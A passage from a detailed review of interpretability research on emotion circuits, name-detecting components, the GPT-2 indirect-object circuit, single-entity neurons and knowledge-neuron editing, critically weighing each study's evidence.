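This is the best evidence so far for neurons that matter more to one emotion than to others, but it doesn't show whether masking makes the model worse at recognising anger or just less likely to answer "anger" whatever the emotion. In the second case, accuracy on angry speech would fall, and accuracy on other speech would rise slightly because the model would mistake less of it for anger. With the margin rule, accuracy on the other emotions did rise slightly in all three models. Counting how often each model wrongly answered "anger" before and after masking would help distinguish the two explanations.

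### Emotion circuits and circular tests

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how models express emotions in their own writing. They gave Llama-3.2-3B descriptions of everyday events and instructed it to reply in one of six emotions. From the hidden states, they calculated a direction v for each emotion at each layer. They then ranked neurons by

a × (w · v),

which is how far the neuron's output, a × w, moves the state along the emotion direction.

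The researchers zeroed the top-ranked neurons and measured the hidden state's remaining projection onto the emotion directions, summed over all 28 layers. Zeroing the top two to four neurons per layer caused most of the drop, and zeroing up to 128 per layer added little. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Removing a few attention heads per layer gave a similar pattern. They concluded that a few components dominate the expression of emotion.

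The test is partly circular because it uses the same score to select the neurons and to measure the effect of removing them. If a neuron has an activation of 4 and w · v is 0.5, it moves the state 2 units along the direction. Zeroing it therefore removes 2 units from that layer's score, whether or not any later component uses the information. The loss can also remain in the residual stream and lower the scores of later layers, so the total may count it many times. The effect levels off partly because the neurons are ranked from largest to smallest contribution, which always gives diminishing returns, so only the steepness of the curve is informative. The comparison with random neurons shows that the ranking found large contributors to the score, but not that the model relied on them.

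A separate test avoids this problem by judging the text itself. Wang and colleagues selected several hundred neurons and heads for each emotion, and called each set a circuit. Without instructing the model to express an emotion, they increased the components' activations by the amounts that normally accompanied the target emotion. GPT-4o-mini classified 99.65 per cent of the replies as having the intended emotional style, compared with 91.22 per cent when the researchers steered the whole residual stream. The circuits were therefore enough to produce the emotions. To show that they were also necessary, the researchers would have to zero them while the model followed an instruction to sound angry, and count how many replies still sounded angry.

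The results were weaker in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing four neurons per layer caused only 18 to 33 per cent of the drop caused by zeroing 512, so the effect no longer depended mainly on a few neurons. For five of the six emotions, removing one random head per layer lowered the score more than removing the top-ranked head. Even at double strength, the circuits produced the intended emotion in only 66 per cent of replies, and in only 18 per cent when that emotion was anger. The researchers had already found that this model resisted steering towards negative emotions, and they suspect its safety training is the cause.

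Zheng and colleagues introduced a different kind of circularity. Because zeroing neurons had mostly raised accuracy, they designed an "adaptive" method that weakens the neurons that differ most between target and non-target sentences. If accuracy on a development set does not fall, the method changes the selection and weakens the neurons further. On separate test data, accuracy then fell by 8 to 14 points for the six emotions. Using separate data guards against overfitting, but the method still searches for an intervention that lowers accuracy. A fair control would run the same search on random neurons and check how much each intervention lowers accuracy on the other emotions.

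Whichever rule is used, the neurons it selects also depend on the text. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) found roughly 100 to 200 emotion neurons per layer in each of several datasets, but only about 10 per layer were common to different datasets. Changing the prompt could also change which emotion a neuron appeared to represent. The neurons Zhao and colleagues selected with the margin rule transferred better between datasets. Masking neurons found with one speech dataset often hurt performance on the same emotion in another, although the effect varied and was least reliable for neutral speech.

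Directions transferred better. Maheswaran and Desarkar calculated emotion directions from artificial scenarios and used them to decide which of two texts expressed a given emotion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the anger direction identified the correct text in 91 per cent of pairs of crowdsourced event descriptions, the same share as a direction calculated from those descriptions. Both figures come from the best layer, so they somewhat overstate how well the directions work.

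A direction can stay the same across texts while the neurons involved change, because many neurons can shift the residual stream along it. GPT-2's "hesitate" neuron, for example, shifts the residual stream along the sentiment direction only in texts that contain a phrase like "would not hesitate". In reviews without such a phrase, other neurons and attention heads have to produce this shift.

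## Names as a category: components that respond to people, places and organisations

A component that responds to names may be tracking any of several things. For example, in the prompt "When Wilson Brown and Madonna landed in Paris, Wilson Brown gave a ticket to", Wilson Brown is an invented person and the natural next word is "Madonna".

| | Wilson Brown | Madonna | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a name? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
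| What type of entity is it? | Person | Person | Place |
| Does the model know the entity? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Should the model copy it next? | No | Yes | No |

A component that is active on all three names but not on "ticket" may detect names. If it is active only on Wilson Brown and Madonna, it may track people. If it is active only on Madonna and Paris, it may track whether the model knows the entity. The bottom row depends on the rest of the sentence as well as the name, because if Madonna had given the ticket, the model would need to copy "Wilson Brown". These roles all differ from tracking one individual, as the Barack Obama neuron studied by Yona and colleagues seems to do.

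Researchers have intervened on components linked to familiarity and to copying, and found that both kinds affect the model's output. Nearly all the evidence for components that detect names or tell their types apart is correlational.

### Finding the names in a text

Probes can find names in a model's activations fairly accurately. In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, Popovič and Färber (2024) trained two probes on GPT-2 XL. One predicted each token's entity type from its hidden state at a single layer. The other used the attention weights of every head in every layer to predict which tokens belonged to the same name.

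The second probe helps because the model reads from left to right. At "York" in "New York Film Festival", the text so far suggests a place, and the name is not clearly an event until "Festival". The researchers therefore gave the whole name the type that the first probe predicted at its last token. On CoNLL2003, a standard set of news articles, this raised F1 from 71.1 to 90.5 per cent on the validation data. On OntoNotes5, which distinguishes more types, F1 rose from 64.4 to 79.4 per cent. The final test scores were 85.1 and 79.3 per cent, still well below the 94.6 and 91.9 per cent of systems trained specifically for the task. Some errors are unavoidable because the model cannot use later words. In "Harry Potter is a book title", nothing before "is" shows that the name refers to a book.

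In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to find where mentions begin and end, regardless of entity type. The probe has 274,000 parameters and reads layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B. It scores how well pairs of tokens match, much as an attention head compares queries with keys. To estimate the probability that a stretch of text is a mention, it combines these scores with a value for the stretch's last token and one for the token after it.

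Across 13 datasets, the probe found 92.6 per cent of the labelled mentions, but only 23.2 per cent of the stretches of text it picked out were labelled. Most of the datasets label only certain types of entity and leave out names inside longer names, so many of these apparent errors were probably correct. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini judge the probe's choices on two datasets and corrected its verdicts using human judgements, which gave a precision of about 90 per cent. That figure is for a broad definition of a mention that includes concepts such as "philosopher" and "oxidation process", which a probe for names alone would have to reject.

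The probe worked almost as well on the first layer as on any later one, and noticeably worse on the last. After one layer, a hidden state probably still contains mostly information about the token itself, so the probe may rely on capital letters and well-known words as much as on information from context. Probes trained on different models also picked out similar stretches of text, overlapping by more than 75 per cent for all but the smallest GPT-type models. Morand and colleagues take this as evidence that models converge on a shared notion of an entity. But the probes were all trained on the same labels, generated by GPT-3.5, which would make them more likely to agree whatever the models had in common.

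Both studies show that information about name boundaries is available early on. Neither changed the model's activations, so they don't show that later layers use it.

### People, places and organisations

Before transformers were widespread, researchers had begun looking for neurons that respond to one type of name. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained linear probes on LSTM networks for translation and language modelling. They defined a neuron as one coordinate of the hidden state and, for each category, counted how many neurons it took to make up a quarter of the probe's total weight.

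A couple of coordinates were enough for months of the year, whereas the weight for locations was spread over many. Sajjad and colleagues describe the same contrast in their survey, using events as the example of a widely spread category. Months are a closed category with fixed members, while locations and events keep gaining new ones. A network can recognise months from a list of twelve words, but it needs clues from the context to recognise an unfamiliar place name, which may involve many coordinates. Even the month coordinate did not respond only to months, since the ten words that activated it most were nine months and "presidential".

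Dalvi and colleagues also zeroed coordinates inside the translation network, starting with those most useful for predicting a word's semantic category. This reduced translation quality more than zeroing the coordinates least important to the network. But the ranking combined all the semantic categories, so the experiment can't show that the network used its month coordinate to translate months.

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) also found attention heads that focus on names. In *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, they trained a transformer to summarise news articles and measured the share of each head's attention that fell on named entities, which made up about a tenth of the words. In the part of the network that writes the summary, each of the three most specialised heads gave names at least twice that share of its attention. One of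 them, the "location head", picked out place names in an article about Iran's nuclear programme.

Twice the baseline is only 20 per cent, so a head at that level still gives most of its attention to other words. One head that seemed to focus on names failed to do so in an article about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong, and another specialised head highlighted "lions". The researchers also trained the same design again from a different starting point and got different specialisations. They proposed forcing the location head to attend to people, to see whether people replaced places in the summary, but left this for future work. Without such a test, these heads might equally be finding words to copy into the summary, since summaries often have to repeat names.

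More recently, in *NER Retriever*, Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025) looked for information about a name's type throughout a model. They took 20 sentences for each of 20 types, such as politicians and mountains, and compared the activations at the last token of each name. If activations reflect type, they should be more similar for two politicians than for a politician and a mountain. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a random same-type pair is more similar than a random mixed pair. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

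Of the 416 sets of activations tested in Llama 3.1 8B, the value vectors in the seventeenth of its 32 blocks scored best, with an AUC of 0.78. An attention head passes on a value vector when it attends to a token, so type information seems to be in a form that later positions could receive. The best scores for Gemma 2 and Mistral were only 0.56 and 0.60. This test is stricter than a probe because it compares raw activations without training anything to pick out the relevant directions, so low scores don't mean the information is missing.

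*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes could tell individual entities apart almost perfectly in early layers, using only 20 dimensions. This is evidence against a sequence in which a model first detects a name, then works out its type, and finally identifies the individual. However, a probe works best at the layer where the information is easiest to read, which may not be where the model computes or uses it.

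*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of the few interventions on entity type. The researchers deactivated 3,000 neurons associated with a concept, then tested the model on facts about members of that concept, such as the name of Tom Hanks's father. In a model with 13 billion parameters, accuracy appeared stable for people, improved for presidents, and fell sharply for Pokémon, superheroes and stars.

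The stable result for people is only weak evidence against person neurons, because recalling the name of Hanks's father requires information about Hanks and perhaps very little about people in general. A better test would use a task that depends on type, such as choosing "who" after a person's name and "which" after a company's. If deactivating the person neurons made the model write "which" after "Tom Hanks", that would show that the model uses them to represent people as a category.

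### Names the model recognises

A model can represent a name without having any information about the entity it refers to. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, regenerated whole multi-token names from hidden states, including names of entities unseen during training. Recognising an entity must therefore involve more than storing its name.

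Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for this signal with sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks break a hidden state into learned directions called features. Training penalises the number of active features, so only a few are active at a time.

The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. At the last token of each name, they measured how often each feature was active on known and on unknown entities. The difference between the two rates was the feature's score for that type of entity.

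To find features that worked for every entity type, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types. For example, a feature that is active on 90 per cent of known players and 10 per cent of unknown ones scores 0.8 for players, but if it scores only 0.2 for songs, its overall score is 0.2. They also excluded features active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. One known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-entity feature was active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often, as expected. The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

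Well-known entities also tend to have names that appear often in training data, so the features could track how familiar a name looks rather than whether the model has facts about the entity. The misspelt "Joordan" fits this explanation at least as well, since a person would probably still recognise the player.

#### Refusing and inventing answers

Ferrando and colleagues then tested the features on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 questions about unknown entities. The unaltered model refused to answer some of them, and adding the unknown-entity direction to its hidden state made it refuse nearly all. Adding this direction could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly less common, and led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker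 in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

These additions were about twice as large as the whole hidden state, so they are poor evidence of what the features do at normal strength. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers altered the weights of every component that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals became much less common, which suggests that the model normally relies on something along that direction. However, the researchers made the comparison with random features only for the steering, so general damage to the model could explain part of the drop.

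How researchers count refusals could also affect the result. Ferrando and colleagues counted them by looking for common phrases about lacking information. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), an audit of the same two features, uses a broader definition that includes replies rejecting the premise of the question. For example, a model that says no such player exists has not invented an answer, even if it uses none of the common phrases.

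#### The heads that fetch facts

When Gemma recalls a fact, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts about the entity to the position where the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues focused on two of these later heads, 18.5 and 20.3. Both attended more to known entities than to unknown ones.

Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name reduced later heads' attention to it, even when the entity was known. Adding the known-entity direction increased it. This suggests that the features alter the keys at the name, which control how strongly later heads attend to it. With less attention on the name, less information about the entity would reach the answer. The researchers did not isolate this route to test whether it also causes the refusals, and the chat model may have a separate route to refusal.

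Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for names in general activate features for unknown names, so the model treats a name as unfamiliar by default. Features for familiar entities, such as Michael Jordan, suppress this default. A second default, that the model cannot answer the question, works similarly. By intervening on these features, the researchers could make the model respond as if it had information it lacked, or the reverse.

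In one case, the model invented the title of a paper by a researcher whose name it recognised, apparently because it treated the familiar name as evidence that it could answer. Recognising an entity is therefore different from being able to recall a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of factual recall by comparing right and wrong answers, and found a feature, active just before the answer, that separated the two with an AUC of 0.73. On ordinary text, this feature responded to statements such as one that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

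### Copying the right name

The fourth property has the most detailed causal evidence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On sentences like this, the model prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

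The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Another group of heads gets the same information less directly, by attending to "went", the word after the first "John", where earlier heads have stored that the previous word was "John".

Next, four inhibition heads at "to" read this record from the second "John". They write a signal that changes the queries of the name-mover heads, making them attend less to both occurrences of "John". The three main name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name into the stream at "to", which raises the logit for "Mary". Two other heads also attend to the names but lower their logits, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

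Wang and colleagues used path patching to find these connections. They replaced a head's output with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, let the replacement affect only a chosen destination, such as the final logits or the queries of the name movers, and measured the change in the logit difference. This can distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that helps another head find it.

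The signal that the early heads passed to the inhibition heads mainly marked the position that later heads should avoid attending to, and carried little information about the name there. Changing the position recorded by the duplicate-token heads and their indirect counterparts reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the inhibition heads.

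This explanation also predicts that the model will make mistakes when both names are repeated. If the sentence "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, both names appear twice, so repetition no longer singles out John. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of such examples, compared with 0.4 per cent when the middle sentence repeated John's name instead of Mary's.

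#### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads then contributed more to the right answer. They had expected the model to fail. They selected the eight most influential of these other heads and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Two others attended to both names equally and copied them, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

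The name movers are therefore not necessary for this task, even though they are the main heads that write the answer in the intact model. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had produced the backup heads, but McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation in models trained without dropout.

When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. But the circuit did poorly on a test of completeness. If it included everything that mattered, removing some of its heads should have had about the same effect on the circuit alone as on the full model. A deliberate search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, and the model could not do the task without those after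 the first layer.

### Whether a name mover is specialised for names

Wang and colleagues tested what three "name mover" heads copy by calculating what each would output if it attended only to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy, but the test used only names, so it can't show whether they specialise in names, as their label suggests, or would copy words such as "purple" or "table" just as well.

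The ablations have a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues replaced each removed output with its average over sentences with other names. This average still indicates that the next word should be a name, but not which one. They chose it partly for this reason, since they wanted to study how the model picks between two names. Their circuit therefore explains why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it answers with a name.

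Evidence from other tasks suggests that the mechanism is copying. Boleda reports that Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in a larger GPT-2 model. Some of its components also help with naming colours, so they must do something more general than handle names. The duplicate-token heads are also more general, because they attend strongly to earlier occurrences of a token even in random sequences without names.

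The reuse of some components doesn't prove that every name mover is a general copier. A head could be able to copy any word it attends to but still attend mainly to names, so that its attention is specialised but its copying isn't. To test this, researchers would need texts that always contain names as distractors, but in which the word to copy is sometimes a name and sometimes an ordinary noun or colour. If removing the name movers and their backups disrupted copying equally for all these words, the label "name mover" would fit the task in which researchers discovered the heads better than it fits the heads' function.

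## Single neurons for single entities

To name Barack Obama's wife, a model has to connect his name to facts about him, whereas it can copy "Mary" from one part of a sentence to another without any information about a particular Mary. A single neuron might connect Obama's name to those facts. Calling it "the Obama neuron" could mean that it responds only to Obama, that the model needs it to recall facts about him, or that it stores those facts.

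### Grandmother cells

The idea that a single neuron can stand for a single entity comes from neuroscience. Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. For a long time, people used the term mostly as a joke or as a contrast to the rival view that each person corresponds to a pattern across many cells.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, found cells that came close to representing single entities. They recorded from 993 units in eight epilepsy patients. Each unit was either one neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. One responded to all seven photographs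 that showed Jennifer Aniston by herself. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

The researchers did not claim that each cell represented only one thing. Some units responded to two individuals, and *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The number of such cells they found, 51 among 993 units, also suggests that many units respond to several things. If a patient could recognise 10,000 people and things, and each unit responded to exactly one, a set of 94 pictures, the average number in the first session, would include the match for only about nine units.

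Neuroscientists now often use the term "concept cell" instead of "grandmother cell". *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother cell, notes that Quian Quiroga rejects the older term for these neurons. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name.

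Researchers can record every neuron in a language model on any text, and can change a neuron's activation to see the effect.

### Searching for an entity's neuron

Yona and colleagues searched seven models for a neuron matching each of 200 entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. The entities were 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television programmes.

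They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are highly active on almost any text, so they compared each activation a with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 general prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in":

z = (a − μ) / σ

A z of 9 means that the activation is nine standard deviations above the neuron's usual level. They then calculated a stability score for each neuron across the prompts about an entity,

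S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

and chose the neuron with the highest score. (Both formulas also add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The score favours neurons that respond strongly to the entity whatever the prompt asks about it. Here are two imaginary neurons with the same average:

| z on three prompts | Mean | Standard deviation | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
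| 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 0.82 | 99 |
| 2, 10, 15 | 9 | 5.35 | 15 |

Squaring the mean also gives strongly negative activations a high score, which makes sense for gated neurons.

The score has two weaknesses. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and two values can be close by chance, which raises the score. A neuron with z values of 3.00 and 3.02 scores about 906, while one with values of 8 and 10 scores only 81, although the second responds three times as strongly. The score also doesn't compare an entity with similar entities, so a neuron for American presidents could score highest for Obama.

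The results suggest that the search mostly avoided general neurons of this kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, it selected 197 different neurons for the 200 entities. Of these, 99 per cent were in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28 layers, although the design does not require this. The two neurons outside those layers were for "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

### Suppressing and injecting

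In the test of necessity described earlier, Yona and colleagues changed the Obama neuron's activation in 20 steps, from its normal level to −3 times that level. At −3, the model lost most of its recall of facts about Obama, but its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed almost intact.

The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues shows how strong this intervention is. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a text about Obama and 0 on a matching text about Trump. Its normal activation is a dose of +1, and 0, its value on the Trump text, is a dose of −1, so each fall of 3 in the activation lowers the dose by 1. Multiplying the activation by −3 takes it from 6 to −18, which lowers the dose from +1 to −7. If a neuron is nearly silent on other entities, zeroing it is a fair test of whether the model needs it, and the result at 0 in the sweep would be better evidence about necessity than the result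 at −3.

Of the neurons chosen for the 200 entities, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which also checked that the neuron was in an early layer and that the model had not broken down. The pass rate was 54 per cent for people and 68 per cent for places. The neurons for George Washington, Mark Twain, Berlin and Chicago were among those that failed.

To test whether one neuron was enough to retrieve an entity's facts, the researchers replaced its name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Where was X born?". At X, they set the neurons in the relevant layer to their average activations across entities. They then changed only the chosen neuron, to

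m + α(v − m),

where m is its average across entities, v is its value for the missing entity and α is the strength of the intervention. If m is 0.5 and v is 6.5, an α of 1 gives the neuron its normal value of 6.5, and an α of 8 gives it 48.5.

The success rates given earlier, 63.3 per cent with the right entity's neuron and 1.8 per cent with the wrong entity's, come from 109 entities. Their neurons had passed the suppression test, and the model could answer the questions about them when it saw their names. The average activations alone also gave a rate of 1.8 per cent, so they contained almost none of the information needed to answer.

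However, 63.3 per cent of 109 entities is 69, about a third of the original 200. Yona and colleagues tried nine values of α, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each entity. This inflates the success rate unless the same search is run on the wrong neurons. They acknowledge that choosing α this way may be optimistic, and propose using a fixed value in future. A neuron that works only at 64 times its normal difference from average is weak evidence about ordinary recall. They also judged most answers by the first token, which the injected neuron might make more likely through a loose association with the entity.

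Using the five highest-scoring neurons instead of one made almost no difference. Under a stricter measure, an entity passed only if the right neuron or neurons restored at least 30 per cent of the answer's normal probability and beat both controls. Of the 131 entities, 74 passed with one neuron and 75 with five.

### The entity or its last word

A neuron for an entity should respond to all the entity's names (high recall) and not to other entities (high precision).

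The evidence for recall is fairly good in Qwen2.5-7B. The search found the same neuron for "FBI" and the bureau's full name, for Paris written in different scripts, and for Obama despite changes in spelling and phrasing. The FBI result is especially useful because the two forms end in different words, so this neuron can't just be detecting the last word. A misspelt "Barack" is a weaker test because it leaves "Obama" intact.

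The evidence for precision is less reassuring. The researchers' own list of neurons contains three that the search chose for two entities each:

| Shared neuron | Entities | Passed the suppression test? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 7726 | Japan; Empire of Japan | Both |
| Layer 2, neuron 10473 | Madrid; Atlético de Madrid | Both |
| Layer 2, neuron 17460 | Troy; Helen of Troy | Troy only |

The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers read the activations at that word. Japan and the Empire of Japan are arguably the same country at different times, but a city and a football club are clearly different entities, as are Troy and Helen of Troy. The neuron's failure on Helen suggests that it has more to do with the place. The only other two names in the list that end in the same word, "Mexico" and "New Mexico", got different neurons. Four pairs is a small sample, but three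 of them shared a neuron, which suggests that the last word often strongly influences which neuron is chosen.

A neuron whose activation depends only on the text so far cannot always distinguish entities whose names start with the same word. "The origin of Paris" and "The origin of Paris Hilton" are identical up to "Paris", so every neuron has the same activation there in both. If the Paris neuron fires on the city's name in the first prompt, it must also fire on "Paris" in the second. The model can only correct this once it reaches "Hilton".

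These results fit together if the neurons work like entries in a vocabulary, each covering several forms of a familiar word or name. Yona and colleagues similarly describe a "latent entity vocabulary". An entry could cover both "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" but still fail to separate two entities called Madrid. Another useful test would be to run the Obama neuron on "Michelle Obama". If it fired as strongly on her name and suppressing it damaged recall of facts about her, "Obama" would be a better label than "Barack Obama". Neurons for titles such as *Cars*, *Up* and *Friends* could be tested the same way, using the ordinary words.

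### Other models

After Qwen2.5 was trained further to follow instructions, the search chose the same neuron as before for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 passed the suppression test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the chosen neurons were again mostly in early layers, but their causal effects were weaker. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy enough that the researchers showed London and Paris instead.

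The results were much weaker in other model families. The table applies the stricter injection measure, with five neurons per entity.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In these four other families, the search selected the same neuron for different forms of a name only 30 to 50 per cent of the time. In OLMo, suppressing an entity's neuron also damaged recall for the comparison entity. The selected neurons tended to be in later layers and were more spread out. If the filter required an early layer in every model, it may have rejected some useful neurons in these families.

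A search for single neurons will also miss any entity that the model represents with several neurons together. Llama and Mistral might identify Obama as reliably as Qwen does, without relying on one neuron to do so. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why the neurons are clearer in Qwen, but this is untested. So far, the evidence for single-entity neurons with strong causal effects comes mainly from one model.

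### Knowledge neurons

Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to an entity, whereas Dai, Dong and colleagues had looked for neurons that help a model produce a particular fact in an influential earlier paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". They called the neurons that contributed most knowledge neurons.

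Their method gradually raises a neuron's activation from 0 to its normal value a, and adds up the resulting changes in the probability P of the right answer:

a × ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt = P(a) − P(0)

Here P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. The total, on the right-hand side, is the probability with the neuron at its normal value minus the probability with it at zero. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.08. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

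They applied this to 27,738 facts, using several differently worded prompts for each. For every prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron, then discarded those that did not recur across most of the fact's prompts. This was meant to remove neurons that responded to the wording rather than the fact.

The researchers selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. They had adjusted the selection threshold until the average was between 2 and 5, so it doesn't show how many neurons BERT needs to store a fact. Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's probability by an average of 29.03 per cent. Only the size of this drop is informative, because the score had already selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Some of the emotion experiments have the same circularity.

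Other results depended less on how the neurons were selected. Doubling the neurons' activations raised the probability of the right answer by 31.17 per cent. The researchers also measured the neurons' activations on web text with the answer hidden. The average activation was 0.485 on text that had originally contained both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on text selected only for containing the subject. The neurons therefore seem to respond to more than the subject's name.

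Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the vectors that these neurons add to the stream. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the neurons are a useful place to intervene, but it is much weaker evidence that they had stored the original fact, because the edit adds the new answer directly.

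The two searches recorded neurons at different positions, which helps explain why one found them in the top layers and the other in the early layers. Dai and colleagues recorded at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, while Yona and colleagues recorded at the name. A neuron near the output can raise the probability of "Dublin" after earlier components have retrieved it, as the late neuron does in the imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit.

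### What the critics tested

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They used pairs of correct and incorrect phrases, such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, one neuron contributed to the singular words "this" and "that", and another to the plural words "these" and "those". The search worked as well for grammar as for facts, and found neurons for both in the same top layers.

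Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", which is consistent with a neuron for grammatical number. However, it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe something singular ("scattered rioting") but more often comes before a plural noun. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

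The effects were also too small to change most of the model's choices. Zeroing the neurons reduced accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points in the four grammar tests for which they report the change. In an earlier evaluation they cite, the same method, applied to facts, produced the intended change 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

I think these results are strong evidence against the claim that a handful of neurons store a fact, but weaker evidence against the claim that the model uses those neurons. Redundancy and self-repair can keep the right answer the most probable one after a neuron is lost, and a 29 per cent fall in probability is a real effect even if the answer stays the same. The search's success on grammar is not a problem in itself, since a model could have neurons for both facts and grammar. But it shows that the method finds whatever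 raises the probability of a word, and does not distinguish between a fact, a rule of grammar and a common phrase as the reason.

Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer to change a fact. After an edit that moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". The toothache example is more damaging. A model could store a fact about capitals in only one direction, or treat Rome as the capital of both countries, but someone who had learned that lawyers treat toothache would surely apply it to tooth pain.

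A successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the original fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, which stopped the model answering correctly, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. In one example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. Layers seemed to carry the fact if restoring them brought the answer back.

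The researchers then edited each fact with ROME at different layers. If editing worked by overwriting a stored fact, it should have worked best at the layers that had restored the answer. In most layers, the correlation between restoration and editing success was close to zero, and in layer 6, ROME's usual target, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success. Adding the restoration results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

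The average editing score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. A new fact can therefore override an old one without replacing it. Similarly, in Yona and colleagues' injection experiment, a neuron that makes the model produce facts about Obama need not contain them.

### Neurons for relations

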